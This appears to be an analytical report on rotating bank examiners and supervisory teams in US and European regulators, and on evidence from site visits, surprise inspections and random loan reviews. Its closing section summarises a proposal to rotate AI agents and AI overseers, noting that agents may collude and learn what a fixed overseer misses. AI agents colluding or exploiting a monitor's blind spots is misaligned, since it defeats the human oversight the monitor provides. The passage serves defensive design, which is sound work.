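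The interviews do not show that rotation would help, even if every account is accurate, because GAO did not compare banks that had long-serving case managers with banks that had new ones. It also warned that its sample could not represent all banks. The comparison between agencies does not isolate the effect of rotation either. GAO found that the OCC generally acted on problems in line with its own rules, but the OCC has consultation meetings and written records of disagreement as well as rotation. The Federal Reserve has both a five-year rule and consultation meetings, and it was still slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. Regulators had identified numerous concerns there and at Signature as early as 2018 without taking enforcement action, and a new examiner who finds a problem is of limited use when the agency already knows about it and hesitates to act.

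The FDIC could test the claim with its own data. It records rating changes made while a report is under review, including whether the examiner-in-charge disagreed. If familiarity makes case managers lenient, changes in a bank's favor should become more common, relative to changes against it, the longer a case manager stays with the bank. Researchers could then check whether the banks that benefited later ran into trouble more often than others with the same final rating.

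Documents from GAO's 2020 review are in some ways better evidence than the interviews, although they come from only eight small banks. Case managers had marked five serious concerns as resolved, but the FDIC's tracking system didn't contain enough information to show why for any of them. In two cases, the bank had only described what it planned to do, and the case manager either took its word or recorded no further checks. According to GAO's follow-up, a more senior manager has had to approve such decisions since January 2022.

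GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 8 letter to FDIC chairman Travis Hill, lists rotating case managers among its priority recommendations for the FDIC. GAO counted another recommendation as implemented because the FDIC had by then established procedures for consulting examination teams at large banks before changing the teams' findings.

### Records that outlast an examiner

A new case manager might be more detached than her predecessor, but she would read the same examiners' reports. If her predecessor had removed a valid finding, she could discover this only if the FDIC had kept the original report. The same is true of a new examiner-in-charge. Recording disagreements in writing therefore makes rotation more useful. It also helps without rotation, because colleagues and internal reviewers can read the record at any time.

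In 2019 the OCC kept few records of how its examiners reached decisions, and GAO found no such account in the workpapers for three large-bank examinations. In two of them, staff had proposed a "matter requiring attention," the OCC's formal notice of a significant problem that a bank must correct, but the final letter omitted it. In one workpaper, staff noted that the bank had started to address the issue and that another regulator planned to look at it later that year, but nobody recorded whether the team dropped the notice for those reasons. In one examination, the letter to the bank was the ninth draft, and the team had deleted the first eight, as OCC policy required.

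The OCC objected that keeping early drafts "serves little purpose" and makes important information harder to find, according to American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture*. This has some force because a successor with nine versions of every letter might not read them. By October 2022 the OCC required its large-bank examiners to record why a proposed matter requiring attention, or a possible violation of law, was left out of the final letter. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation on drafts, although its account of the change does not establish that the OCC now keeps them. The short explanation is probably more useful to a successor than the drafts, provided the person who writes it is frank.

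The OCC still does not centrally track the informal recommendations its examiners give banks, and it has resisted GAO's advice to do so. Examiners sometimes make these recommendations only orally, and banks are free to ignore them. OCC policy forbids using them as a gentler first step when a problem deserves a formal notice. Without central tracking, an examiner who takes over a bank may be unable to tell whether her predecessor missed a weakness or raised it informally over several years.

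The FDIC used to discard even more, generally deleting everything except the final report for banks with satisfactory ratings once the next examination was complete. An examiner who took over after her predecessor's two permitted examinations would normally have found workpapers from only the second. If he had made the same mistake in both, she could not have seen how it began. In 2021 the FDIC started keeping workpapers for three examination cycles, and it made the change permanent in 2023. At banks where it alternates with state examiners, it keeps them for at least two of its own examinations.

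Keeping the papers helps only if they show what the examiner did. Before an examination, FDIC staff write a plan listing the areas of highest risk. In the eight small-bank examinations GAO checked, the final reports covered 41 of the 48 areas listed. The other seven came from two banks, even though both examination files included a statement that the examiners had followed the plan. One report left out three areas related to the bank's sensitivity to market risk, yet the bank's rating for that component improved from 2 to 1.

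The FDIC explained that reports concentrate on problems, so an area missing from a report may have been checked and found to have nothing wrong. A successor cannot tell whether that happened or nobody examined the area. GAO asked for case managers to document how examiners had dealt with any missing area. The FDIC tightened its rules on changing the plan but declined in 2023 to go further.

### When an examiner leaves for a bank

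When an examiner leaves to work for a bank she has examined, both the OCC and the FDIC have a policy of reviewing her recent workpapers to judge whether the prospect of a job influenced her work. The FDIC's policy covers an examiner-in-charge who joins a bank she examined in the previous 18 months. A colleague checks whether her conclusions were sound and well supported and whether her recommendations were reasonable.

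Like rotation, the review has someone new look at an earlier examiner's work. It also acts as a deterrent if examiners know about it. But the FDIC introduced the policy in 2004 without a reliable way of knowing when to apply it. In 1993 the agency had stopped requiring departing staff to report their new jobs, and it relied on examiners to withdraw from an examination if they began negotiating for a job with the bank. An examiner who finished an examination in March and began negotiating in April would not have had to withdraw, so the FDIC might never have reread her work. The agency began asking departing examiners about their plans in 2021 and made the practice permanent in 2022.

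The OCC was already using a questionnaire, which 86 employees leaving for banks or related companies completed between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank's own officials. The relationships that rotation is supposed to limit were thus often how people found their next employer, though this does not show that they had been lenient. In 2019 the OCC revised its instructions for these reviews, including the questions reviewers ask and how supervisors should respond to bad answers.

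Such a review can show that an examiner ignored information she had, but it is much less likely to reveal that the bank gave her false documents, because the reviewer reads her analysis of those same documents.

### Fewer separate readings since 2025

The number of people who form their own view of a bank also depends on staffing and on how often examiners visit. The FDIC lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, so it has fewer people to rotate into each post and less experience to pass on. This is consistent with the bankers' complaints in the survey that Alix reported.

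In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its staff to rely as far as possible on the examinations of a bank's main state or federal supervisor instead of conducting their own. This spares banks duplicate work, but it can mean that only one agency examines the bank independently. If two agencies each had a 30% chance of finding a concealed problem and looked independently, the chance that at least one would find it would be 51%. If the second agency only read the first one's report, the chance would stay close to 30%.

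Longer examination cycles have a similar effect. In 2024, GAO reported that regulators could generally wait 18 months between examinations, instead of 12, only if a bank had less than $3 billion in assets and met other conditions. The recent changes put more banks on longer cycles. Moving from a 12-month to an 18-month cycle reduces a bank's examinations over six years from six to four. If each examination is a fresh look with the same illustrative 30% chance of finding a lasting problem, the chance of finding it over those six years falls from 88% to 76%.

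A longer examination cycle also lengthens the time one person can lead examinations of a bank under the FDIC's two-examination limit. A successor takes charge two years after her predecessor's first examination if visits are annual, and three years after it if they are 18 months apart. Where the FDIC alternates with a state, its own examinations can be 36 months apart. If the limit counts only those, one person could lead the FDIC's work at a bank for six years before a colleague took charge, although state examiners would visit in between.

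Some of the remaining evidence will come from the banks themselves. The Federal Reserve told examiners to let a bank's internal auditors confirm that the bank has fixed a problem, as long as the examiners consider those auditors satisfactory. Internal auditors can be misled, as they were at Daiwa, where they relied on forged statements.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that examiners had been spending too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on the financial risks that cause banks to fail. Silicon Valley Bank's failure gives this argument some support, since its examiners had raised many concerns without getting the most important ones fixed. Critics, including Bowman's predecessor Michael Barr, objected that weak management and poor controls often appear before losses, so examiners who wait for financial damage will act too late.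 The FDIC had meanwhile withdrawn a proposal for enforceable standards on governance and risk management, which GAO had seen as a way for examiners to act earlier on such weaknesses.

Better-focused examinations could make up for less frequent ones. With the illustrative figures above, each examiner's chance of finding the problem would have to rise from 30% to about 41% for four examinations to be as likely to find it as six were.

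## Rotation in the European Central Bank's supervisory teams

The European Central Bank (ECB) aims to change the person who leads the supervision of each large euro-area bank every three to five years, roughly as often as US agencies change their lead examiners at large banks. But most of that person's team works for national authorities, and the ECB cannot decide when they move. So a new leader with no ties to the bank may still learn about it mainly from colleagues who have followed it for years.

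### Who is on a team

The ECB took over supervision of the euro area's most important banks in November 2014, and in 2018 it directly supervised 119 banking groups. Each group has a joint supervisory team that assesses its risks, proposes inspections and carries out supervisory decisions. According to the ECB's web page *Joint Supervisory Teams*, a coordinator at the ECB leads the team. Sub-coordinators from the national authorities each handle a particular subject or country, and the other members are experts.

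The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), a review by the body that audits EU institutions, gives average team sizes for five groups of banks. The table shows the group to which the ECB assigns the most staff.

| Employer | Average full-time posts per team | Who decides when staff move |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | 11.5 | ECB |
| Authority of the bank's home country | 22.7 | That authority |
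| Other national authorities | 9.4 | Those authorities |

The ECB can reject a national authority's candidate, but all 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire said it had never done so. The ECB had no procedure for judging candidates' qualifications, and it told the auditors that data protection rules limited what it could ask about them.

### The rule and the five-year plan

The term of three to five years applies to coordinators. Under the ECB's *Supervisory Manual* (2024), other members should also rotate regularly, though not all at the same time. The manual is not legally binding, and the ECB can depart from it in a particular case if it has good reason.

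Danièle Nouy chaired the ECB's Supervisory Board while staff were working out the details of the rotation policy. In *State of play regarding the nationality of Joint Supervisory Team coordinators*, a letter to a member of the European Parliament, Nouy (2017) wrote that rotation helps to avoid supervisory capture and helps staff develop professionally, and that it should preserve the institution's knowledge. She did not present rotation as a way to check a predecessor's work, and a new coordinator could follow the policy exactly without reopening an old decision.

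The ECB planned to rotate all its own team members within five years, moving a first group from January 1, 2018, and further groups each year. Someone who had joined a team in November 2014 could therefore have stayed with the same bank for about eight years under this plan. The ECB had announced a tighter limit for coordinators in March 2015.

It is unclear how much of this the ECB carried out. The ECB's annual report for 2018, the year of the first planned moves, describes staffing at length but does not give the number of people who rotated. The staffing section of the annual report for 2025 (ECB, 2026) does not give one either. Financial News' *More than 130 ECB staff apply for ‘job swap’ amid HR overhaul* reports on a portal that the ECB opened in late 2024 for employees who want to exchange jobs. The figure of 130 covers the whole ECB, including staff whose work has nothing to do with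 banks, and it counts people who expressed interest in a swap, whether or not they moved.

### Supervisors from the bank's home country

A coordinator should generally not come from the country where the bank has its head office. In 2016, the European Court of Auditors found that 18 of 123 coordinators did. They supervised Belgian, German, Spanish and Italian banks, mostly smaller ones. The ECB did not consider the rule legally binding, but it had already decided to reassign these coordinators in three stages. Nouy expected the last of them to move by August 2017.

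The auditors also found that people from the bank's home country largely staffed the teams, making up at least 70% of the staff in most teams for the top group of banks. This is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, where the home country's authority supplied only 52% of the posts. The 70% figure may include ECB employees of the same nationality, or it may leave out ECB employees altogether, since the home authority supplied 71% of the national staff. On either figure, the home country's authority was the largest single source of staff.

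National supervisors may have reasons to see a bank favorably. Before 2014 they supervised these banks without the ECB, so a problem from those years could reflect badly on their agency. They may also worry about local lending and jobs, as Agarwal and colleagues inferred about lenient state examiners in the United States. Both motives would remain after the ECB changed the coordinator. However, the auditors did not test whether teams with more home-country staff were more lenient, so this is only a plausible risk.

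The coordinator also had little influence over the careers of national staff. She directed their work on the team, but their own authority appraised them. Of the national authorities that answered the questionnaire, 80% had received feedback from the ECB on their team members, but only 33% took it into account in their own appraisals. Staff have only a weak incentive to report bad news to the coordinator if her opinion hardly affects their promotion. In the Argentine bank, by contrast, the superiors who read an officer's ratings also decided how much business to give that officer.

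Some of this has changed. *Decision (EU) 2019/976 of the European Central Bank* (2019) lays down principles for setting objectives and sharing feedback within the teams. The ECB has also arranged temporary staff exchanges with national authorities (*Temporary staff swaps between staff in Banking Supervision*, 2021). The IMF's *Euro Area* (2025) concludes that euro-area banking supervision has become significantly stronger since the previous assessment, but this general conclusion does not settle whether rotation works. The auditors' figures on the teams' make-up are a decade old, and newer ones would show whether the teams now depend less on home-country staff.

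### A new coordinator among people who stay

Suppose a Portuguese coordinator takes over the team for an Austrian bank. She notices that the bank has renewed a large loan to a hotel group three times, and the file describes each renewal as routine. She asks the Austrian sub-coordinator about them. He has followed the bank since 2014 and raised no objection to the first renewal. He knows more about the loan than anyone else on the team, but he has the most to lose if it was bad all along.

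She could check his answer against the loan documents, but they may be in German. In 2018, 35 of the 119 banking groups asked to receive formal ECB decisions in an EU language other than English, and many banks presumably keep their loan files in the local language too. The ECB's coordinator is in a similar position to the Chinese officials Weber described, who depended on native advisers and long-serving subordinates, though she has far better records and professional colleagues. The rotation rule makes her more independent of the bank, but she also has to rely more on the people who know it.

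The organization of the work can add to this dependence. An internal ECB review from December 2015, which the European Court of Auditors cites, found that sub-coordinators essentially assigned the tasks in the largest teams, and that the coordinator sometimes knew little about how efficiently they did so. Most coordinators for smaller banks led two to four teams, and one led five, so a newcomer had to get to know several banks at once.

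Leaving the sub-coordinators in place preserves the team's institutional memory, the same reason the FDIC gave for not rotating its case managers. Staggering the sub-coordinators' moves could also preserve it, but the ECB would need the national authority's agreement, because only that authority can move its own employees.

### The anti-money-laundering authority's exceptions

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will also use joint supervisory teams. From 2028 it will directly supervise financial institutions that operate in at least six member states and have a high risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. Each institution will have a team led by an AMLA coordinator.

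In December 2025 AMLA published draft rules for these teams. Under AMLA's *Article 12 The JST Coordinator* (2025), the coordinator must rotate, but AMLA may shorten or extend the term in justified cases, such as a conflict of interest or an internal reorganization. AMLA may also keep a coordinator whose specific knowledge or experience is needed for continuity. It must record its reasons and retain the record. The article does not specify the length of the standard term.

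The exception for continuity is sensible in an emergency, such as a large investigation a few months from completion. But it could also undermine the rule, because almost any coordinator who has spent years on an institution knows things a successor would not. A coordinator whom everyone considers indispensable may be the one whose work most needs a second look, since her colleagues have come to rely on her account. If she expects an extension, she also has less reason to worry about what a successor will find. The written justification offers some protection, particularly if someone outside the team reads it.

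According to a recital in AMLA's draft *ITS on cooperation for the purposes of direct supervision* (2025), rotation should promote impartiality and make supervision more consistent across countries. This stated purpose is also narrower than uncovering concealment. Like the ECB's five-year plan, the requirement does not cover the team's national members.

The draft is not yet law. *AMLA Regulation*, an online tracker of EU anti-money-laundering rules, records that AMLA sent the final version to the European Commission on July 15, 2026, and lists no date of entry into force. AMLA (2026) announced the final version on July 21 and said the standards will apply once the Commission adopts them. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA publishes its final report on draft ITS on cooperation* (2026), the final version keeps the rotation of coordinators and gives all team members equal access to information.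 The exceptions described here come from the December draft and may have changed.

### Inspectors from another country

On-site inspections can also provide an outsider's view of a bank. A separate team under a head of mission conducts them, so the inspectors can bring fresh judgment even if the joint supervisory team has not changed for years.

In 2015 most of these inspectors came from within the country. The European Court of Auditors counted 235 inspections up to October of that year. The ECB's inspection division led 29 of them, or 12%, and the ECB supplied 8% of the inspectors. National authorities supplied the rest, and most heads of mission came from an authority that already supervised the bank, either at home or in another country where it operated. The auditors recommended that the ECB send more of its own staff and have people from other countries lead a larger share of inspections.

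In 2015 national authorities were becoming less willing to send inspectors abroad, partly because they bore the cost. The ECB agreed that September to pay for travel but not salaries. In 2018 it began offering inspectors temporary ECB contracts that covered salary, travel and accommodation, and the authorities' staff took up 128 of them that year. The ECB wanted cross-border missions to make inspection methods more uniform and to add the perspective of supervisors from outside the inspected bank's country. The number of contracts does not show whether these inspectors found more problems than local teams would have.

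A mixed team avoids part of the Portuguese coordinator's difficulty. An Austrian inspector can read the hotel loan's documents and explain the local insolvency law, while a Spanish colleague who has never dealt with the bank can ask why it keeps renewing the loan. Both see the documents at the same time, so the Spanish inspector does not have to rely on a summary that someone wrote years earlier.

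The head of mission also has more control over the findings than an FDIC examiner, whose report a case manager can revise. The ECB's inspection division may ask her to change the substance of a report, but she can refuse. The division must then record her refusal, and the bank receives her version.

The inspectors are less independent in choosing where to look. The joint supervisory team requests the inspection, and its coordinator agrees the scope with the head of mission beforehand. If the team has long considered the hotel loans sound, it may ask for an inspection of the bank's computer security instead. The ECB may not approve even a justified request. The teams asked for 576 inspections in 2015, and the ECB approved 250. It did not approve some of the others because it or the national authorities lacked the staff.

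### What a new coordinator inherits

A new coordinator gets access to IMAS, the information system that euro-area supervisors share. In 2016 it was an unreliable record of earlier inspections. The European Court of Auditors found that national authorities could keep some of their working papers elsewhere and that nobody checked whether inspectors had uploaded the required documents. In its standard instructions, the ECB did not ask heads of mission to store evidence that had not led to a finding. Inspectors graded the severity of each finding only in their working papers, so a new coordinator could not see the grades in the final report.

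The ECB has since improved the system. In 2018 it added a module for tracking findings and the measures that banks had to take. In 2025 it introduced a tiered approach that gives priority to severe findings and lets banks confirm online that they have fixed a problem, so that supervisors can close minor findings more quickly and spend the time on more important work. However, a new coordinator may see an issue marked as closed when the evidence is the bank's own statement. The risk is modest for a single minor finding, but five minor findings about the same department might together have been worth investigating.

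Much of the data in the system also comes from the banks themselves. According to the ECB's 2018 description, banks sent their regular reports to the national authority, which made the first quality checks and passed the reports on. These checks can catch a missing figure or an inconsistent total, but they are less likely to catch a bank that consistently reports a bad loan as good.

AnaCredit, a loan database, comes closer to independent evidence. Since late 2018 it has collected information from lenders across the euro area on individual loans to companies, including whether the borrower is in default. If the hotel group also borrows from two other banks and both report it in default, the coordinator has a reason to question the Austrian bank's view, whatever her sub-coordinator tells her. The Argentine registry allowed the same comparison. In 2018 the ECB acknowledged that gaps in coverage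 and small mismatches with other supervisory data might limit how much supervisors could use AnaCredit.

Banks' revisions to their supervisory reports are another source, which may help researchers more than coordinators. As with American call reports, researchers could check whether revisions become more frequent after a newcomer takes over. Since June 2025 the ECB has asked banks to explain significant revisions, and these explanations would help to separate hidden problems from ordinary mistakes, which are common. The ECB attributes persistent data-quality problems mainly to computer systems, human error and misread requirements.

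Supervisors now also have AI tools for searching this material. In its annual report for 2025, the ECB describes Athena, a text-analysis platform that it upgraded with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Supervisors can use it to find information and analyze or summarize documents. The ECB has also introduced AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents, and is developing more. It expects these tools to make analysis faster and more consistent and to leave supervisors more time for decisions that need judgment.

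The speed could help a newcomer. The Portuguese coordinator might ask for every mention of the hotel group since 2014 and discover a concern that an inspector raised in 2017 and nobody pursued. She could do this without asking the sub-coordinator, so she would depend on him less. Such a search also makes it more worthwhile to keep drafts and working papers that no successor would have time to read in full.

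Consistency is less clearly a benefit when rotation is meant to produce a different reading. Two coordinators who read a long file themselves may notice different things, but if both rely on the same tool's summary and it omits the 2017 concern, both may miss it. The ECB's account of the tools gives no figures on how often they omit something important. A coordinator can guard against omissions by reading the original documents, at least for the largest loans, but those documents will also contain any false information the bank gave its supervisors about the hotel group.

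## Site visits and repeat loan reviews as sources of independent evidence

If a bank's own documents may be false, a new reviewer needs evidence from somewhere else. Several studies measure what reviewers add when they choose which loans to read, visit the bank or arrive without warning. These studies help separate the effect of a new reviewer from the effect of new evidence.

### The loan that passed on the fourth attempt

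The loan officers who resubmitted applications until they passed worked at a large European bank, where a computer program decided consumer loan applications. Officers entered the customer's income, living costs, assets and debts. The program combined these with other data, such as an outside credit score, into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and rejected any application that missed a cut-off. Officers could not overrule it, but they could change the figures and resubmit. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of their salaries, depended on the loans they made and not on whether customers repaid them.

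*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* describes one application, for €4,000, from May 2009. The officer first entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, which gave the customer a rating of 12, one grade short of the cut-off of 11. She changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. She then changed the debts to €19,000, which made it fail again, put them back to €10,000 and made the loan. The bank's official systems kept only the last version, so anyone who took over the customer would have found an ordinary loan that met the rules.

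The study covers 242,011 applications from May 2008 to June 2010, which officers put through the program 442,255 times. On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged. Applications that first scored 12, which would have passed under the old cut-off, now failed, and officers made an average of 0.83 more attempts on each.

Repeated attempts predicted default at the two cut-offs, which they should not have done if officers were only correcting typing errors. Among loans that ended up exactly at the old cut-off, 12.15% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of the others. At the new cut-off, the figures were 10.11% and 7.83%. At other ratings, the number of attempts made no clear difference. Loans were also more likely to default if the officer had made her attempts in quick succession or had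 lowered the debts or costs she entered for the customer. Leaving out a debt was easier than overstating income, which required a supporting document.

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, the published version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the incentives behind this manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They found manipulation among officers throughout the bank, and low performers manipulated more toward the end of the year.

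The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans afterward. Reviewers could detect a false income from a salary certificate, because the employer had written it, but to find a missing debt they needed another lender's records or a history of the officer's entries. One risk-management system had kept every attempted entry, though officers generally did not know this and the bank had rarely used the system. The officer had made the entries herself but could not delete them, and they showed the debts she reported falling from €23,000 to €10,000.

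### A second reader with the same file

Banks often require a second employee to approve a loan officer's ratings. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) found in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* that this control led loan officers in small business lending to propose inflated ratings. The credit officers who approved the ratings expected the inflation and reversed part of it.

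A credit officer can expect inflation without knowing which ratings are inflated. If ratings are on average one grade too favorable and she lowers them all by one grade, she will be right on average, but too harsh on honestly rated borrowers and too lenient on those with the most inflated ratings. A loan officer who foresees this has a reason to inflate all her ratings, if only to protect her sound clients. A credit officer who reviews the ratings without further evidence may therefore make them less reliable.

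### Choosing loans at random

Under the Shared National Credit Program, examiners from the three US federal bank regulators review large loans that several lenders share. Until 2018 the program covered loans of more than $20 million held by at least three unaffiliated institutions. The lead lender, called the agent bank, submits its own rating of each loan: pass, special mention, substandard, doubtful or loss. Researchers number these grades from 1 to 5.

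*Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage* (Gaul, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses the way the program selected loans between 2007 and 2015. Each year the program picked some loans deliberately, for example because of their industry's performance. It drew others at random, at rates that depended on the loan's size, its previous rating and the type of lender. Banks had to submit their ratings before they knew which loans examiners would read. The submitted rating therefore shows roughly what the bank would have reported without a review, and comparing it with the rating after the examination shows what the review changed.

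The sample contains 34,113 yearly loan records, and examiners read about 30% of the loans. Those loans ended up an average of 0.047 grades worse than the bank had rated them, or 0.043 after allowing for the examiners' deliberate choice of some loans. That is roughly one extra one-grade downgrade for every 21 to 23 loans. Unread loans kept the bank's own rating. Before the examinations, banks had changed their ratings of read and unread loans by almost exactly the same amount, as expected if chance determined which loans examiners read.

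Gaul and colleagues say that examination made loan ratings 41.8% timelier. Over a year, the ratings of loans that examiners did not review worsened by about 0.110 grades. The ratings of reviewed loans worsened by an additional 0.046 grades, a 41.8% larger decline. The word "timelier" assumes that the bank would eventually have made the same downgrades itself. The numbers would be the same if the examiners were merely harsher.

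The claim that banks' first ratings were inflated is based on a longer set of 203,389 records, in which ratings worsened by an average of 0.069 grades a year. The researchers' model assumes that loans move between grades with fixed yearly probabilities. Once the moves into and out of each grade balance, the average rating stays the same. In this model, a continuing drift toward worse grades means that the loans began with better ratings than this long-run average, and the researchers call this gap inflation.

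Some of the drift has an innocent explanation. Banks seldom make new loans to borrowers they already consider substandard, so most loans can honestly start at the top grade, from which they can only fall. The better evidence is that facts known at the outset predicted the drift. Ratings fell 0.085 grades a year more for the fifth of loans with the highest interest margins than for the fifth with the lowest, so banks were apparently charging for risks that their ratings did not show. Even this may partly reflect a coarse scale, since a loan can be riskier than average and still deserve a pass rating.

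The examinations also seem to have affected loans that examiners did not read. When examiners read a larger share of a bank's loans, the bank rated the unread ones more harshly in its next submission. For every 10 percentage point increase in the share read, banks downgraded unread loans by about 0.066 grades more on average. The share of loans that examiners downgraded had no clear effect, so Gaul and colleagues conclude that banks learned from the examinations and were not just reacting to the threat of downgrades. However, the estimated effect of examiner downgrades is very imprecise, and banks may have rated loans more harshly because they expected examiners to return after reviewing their oil loans.

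Random selection may also discourage concealment. Suppose a bank has inflated the ratings of ten loans, examiners read each loan with a probability of 20%, and they recognize an inflated rating half the time. Their chance of catching at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The bank faces this risk every year, whereas the Argentine loan officers could stay quiet until their third year with a borrower. The study does not measure this deterrent effect, because every loan in the random draw faced possible selection. Random selection also does not change what is in the file, so an examiner can read a selected loan carefully and still pass it if the borrower's debts are missing from the file.

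### What examiners learn on site

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, measured how much examiners' ratings add to the data that regulators already hold. They used 25,245 examinations from 2005 to 2023 of 2,593 bank holding companies (companies that own banks). Only the Federal Reserve supervises these companies as a whole, and it rated them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

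The researchers first used a model to predict each rating from the company's previous rating and accounting figures such as size, equity and profits. Its simplest version explained 72.5% of the variation in ratings. They then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and subtracted it from the actual rating. If the model predicts 2.3 and the examiner gives a 3, her departure from the model is 3 − 2 = 1.

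Ratings differed from the prediction by an average of 0.219 grades, ignoring direction. Because the differences are whole numbers, at least 78% of the ratings matched the prediction exactly. Examiners may have learned more than this suggests, because anything an earlier examiner discovered and built into the previous rating counts as already known.

Examiners' departures from the model were 0.027 grades larger when they worked on site, about 12% of the average departure. That amounts to a one-grade difference in 27 of every 1,000 examinations. The effect came mainly from privately held companies, where departures were about 0.043 grades larger on site. Working on site made almost no difference at publicly traded companies, which investors and analysts already follow. Departures were 0.033 grades smaller for examiners based more than 50 miles away than for those within 25 miles.

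Like the extra bad loans that banks reported after federal examinations, a departure from the predicted rating may reflect new information or only stricter standards. Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that strictness alone should not depend on whether an examiner visits the bank or on how much the public knows about it. The larger departures on site and at private companies therefore suggest that examiners had new information. After the researchers adjusted for each examiner's usual strictness, the remaining departures still predicted what companies did next. A company's assets were about 6% smaller in the year after a rating one grade worse than predicted, with or without this adjustment.

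The first argument is stronger. A bad rating can bring restrictions whether or not the company deserves it, so a company might also shrink after a mistaken rating. Loan performance is more informative, and it fits the information account poorly. If examiners gave unexpectedly good ratings because they had discovered good news, the companies' loans should have done well. Instead, nonperforming loans rose by 0.1 percentage points of assets, from an average of 1.3%. In many of these cases, the examiners had probably missed or tolerated problems. After unexpectedly harsh ratings, nonperforming loans did not clearly change, which could mean that the examiner was wrong or that the company dealt with the problem.

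The effect of distance is ambiguous too. An examiner who works nearby may know the local economy better, or she may know the bank's managers too well. Either could make her rating differ from the model's.

One of the study's robustness checks covered 14,230 examinations where the examiner had changed. In these, on-site work changed the size of departures from the previous rating by only 0.003 grades. The researchers suggest that this smaller sample had too little variation to detect the effect. But that should have made the estimate less precise, and its margin of error was about the same as in the full sample. Perhaps examiners learn more from a visit when they already know the bank and can see what has changed, or perhaps newcomers depart from the previous rating wherever they work. The effect of distance did persist after a change of examiner, so newcomers may still gain something from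 being close to a bank.

### Arriving without warning

Surprise inspections give a clearer measure of what banks had left out of their reports. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019) studied Italian mutual banks, which are small local lenders, between 2010 and 2017. Each year the Bank of Italy listed eligible banks, generally weaker ones, and ranked them with a confidential algorithm. The number of available inspectors determined how many of them it inspected. In an average year, it inspected 77 eligible banks and did not inspect the other 66.

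The researchers never saw the ranking rule, but the two groups looked alike beforehand, so the comparison is close to a random experiment. It falls short of one because the authority also added about seven banks a year at its own discretion, for instance after a whistleblower's tip.

The banks did not know that they were on the list or when inspectors might come. In the first quarter after an inspection, inspected banks' stock of loans to effectively insolvent borrowers rose by about 3.6% relative to uninspected banks. A bank with €50 million of such loans would have recognized another €1.8 million. Money set aside for loan losses rose by 3.8%. The increases were confined to that quarter, which suggests that the borrowers were already in trouble before the inspection.

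Besides a bank's monthly reports, inspectors could see the borrower's original application, the papers behind the bank's approval, the collateral records, and emails and letters between the bank and the borrower. The bank had produced much of this material, so it was not fully independent. But employees had written it for other purposes, before they knew that an inspector would read it, and the borrower had the other side of the correspondence. To mislead the inspectors, a bank would have needed to falsify years of papers in advance.

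Inspectors could order a bank to reclassify a loan, so stricter judgment may explain some of the increase. But the later lending suggests the inspectors were often right. Inspected banks sharply cut credit to the firms whose loans they had just reclassified, and new lending shifted toward more productive firms. Productivity is a useful check because the researchers calculated it from firms' data, not from the inspectors' opinions.

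*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* studied two special inspection programs in Portugal, in 2012 and 2013, that also largely surprised the banks. According to Passalacqua and colleagues, the paper found that inspections reduced lending to "zombie" firms, which survive only because banks keep lending to them.

### The new person and the new evidence

A site visit often brings in both new reviewers and new evidence. In *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis compared two ways European supervisors checked banks' commercial property loans in 2021 and 2022. Inspection teams, separate from the regular supervisors, went into 22 banks for up to three months each. The regular supervisors took part in a desk-based review of 15 other banks. The inspectors often found that property valuations were out of line with the market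 and that banks did not rotate their appraisers enough.

After an inspection, banks' provisions for losses, as a percentage of their nonperforming property loans, rose by 12 to 14 percentage points compared with 44 banks that had neither an inspection nor a desk review. The increase lasted at least two years. The increase after a desk review was smaller and disappeared after two quarters.

The inspected banks had new people looking at new evidence, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. These banks also received an average of 13.5 corrective measures each, compared with about 5 after a desk review. The ECB had chosen them for their risk, not at random. Provisions are also an imperfect sign of concealment. If a bank with €60 million set aside against €100 million of nonperforming loans recognizes another €20 million of such loans and sets aside €12 million for them, it has revealed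 a substantial problem, but its ratio of provisions to nonperforming loans stays at 60%.

No study here varied the reviewer and the evidence separately, so dividing the credit between them takes some judgment. Much depends on whether the misleading part of a record is a fact or an opinion. When facts are falsified, nearly all the benefit of a second look comes from the independent evidence. In the €4,000 loan, for example, every reader of the official file would see debts of €10,000, and a stricter newcomer could reject the loan only by also rejecting honest customers with the same figures. The system that kept every attempt would have exposed the change even to the officer's existing manager, as the custodian's own statement would have done at Daiwa.

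A new person can do more on their own when the facts are already in the file and somebody has judged them too leniently. This was probably true of some of the downgrades in the Shared National Credit Program, since anyone who looked up a loan's terms could see a high interest margin. An examiner willing to disagree with the bank could question the rating without finding a secret document.

A typical Italian inspection team had three inspectors from Rome, to reduce the risk of capture, and two from the local office, who knew the area's firms but could not lead the team. But without the emails and credit files, all five would have had to judge the bank by its own monthly reports.

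## Replacing AI agents and AI reviewers

Where AI systems both do the work and check it, an organization could rotate the systems. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose this for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They list the ways people combat collusion, such as fines, rewards for whistleblowers and staff rotation, and look for an AI counterpart to each. For rotation, they suggest changing an agent's model version, the partners it works with, or the systems that oversee it.

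Their reasoning resembles the case for rotating bank examiners. An AI overseer that stays in place may recognize only the kinds of collusion it has already seen, and the agents under it may learn what it misses. They also recommend mixing models from different developers, since copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same behavior.

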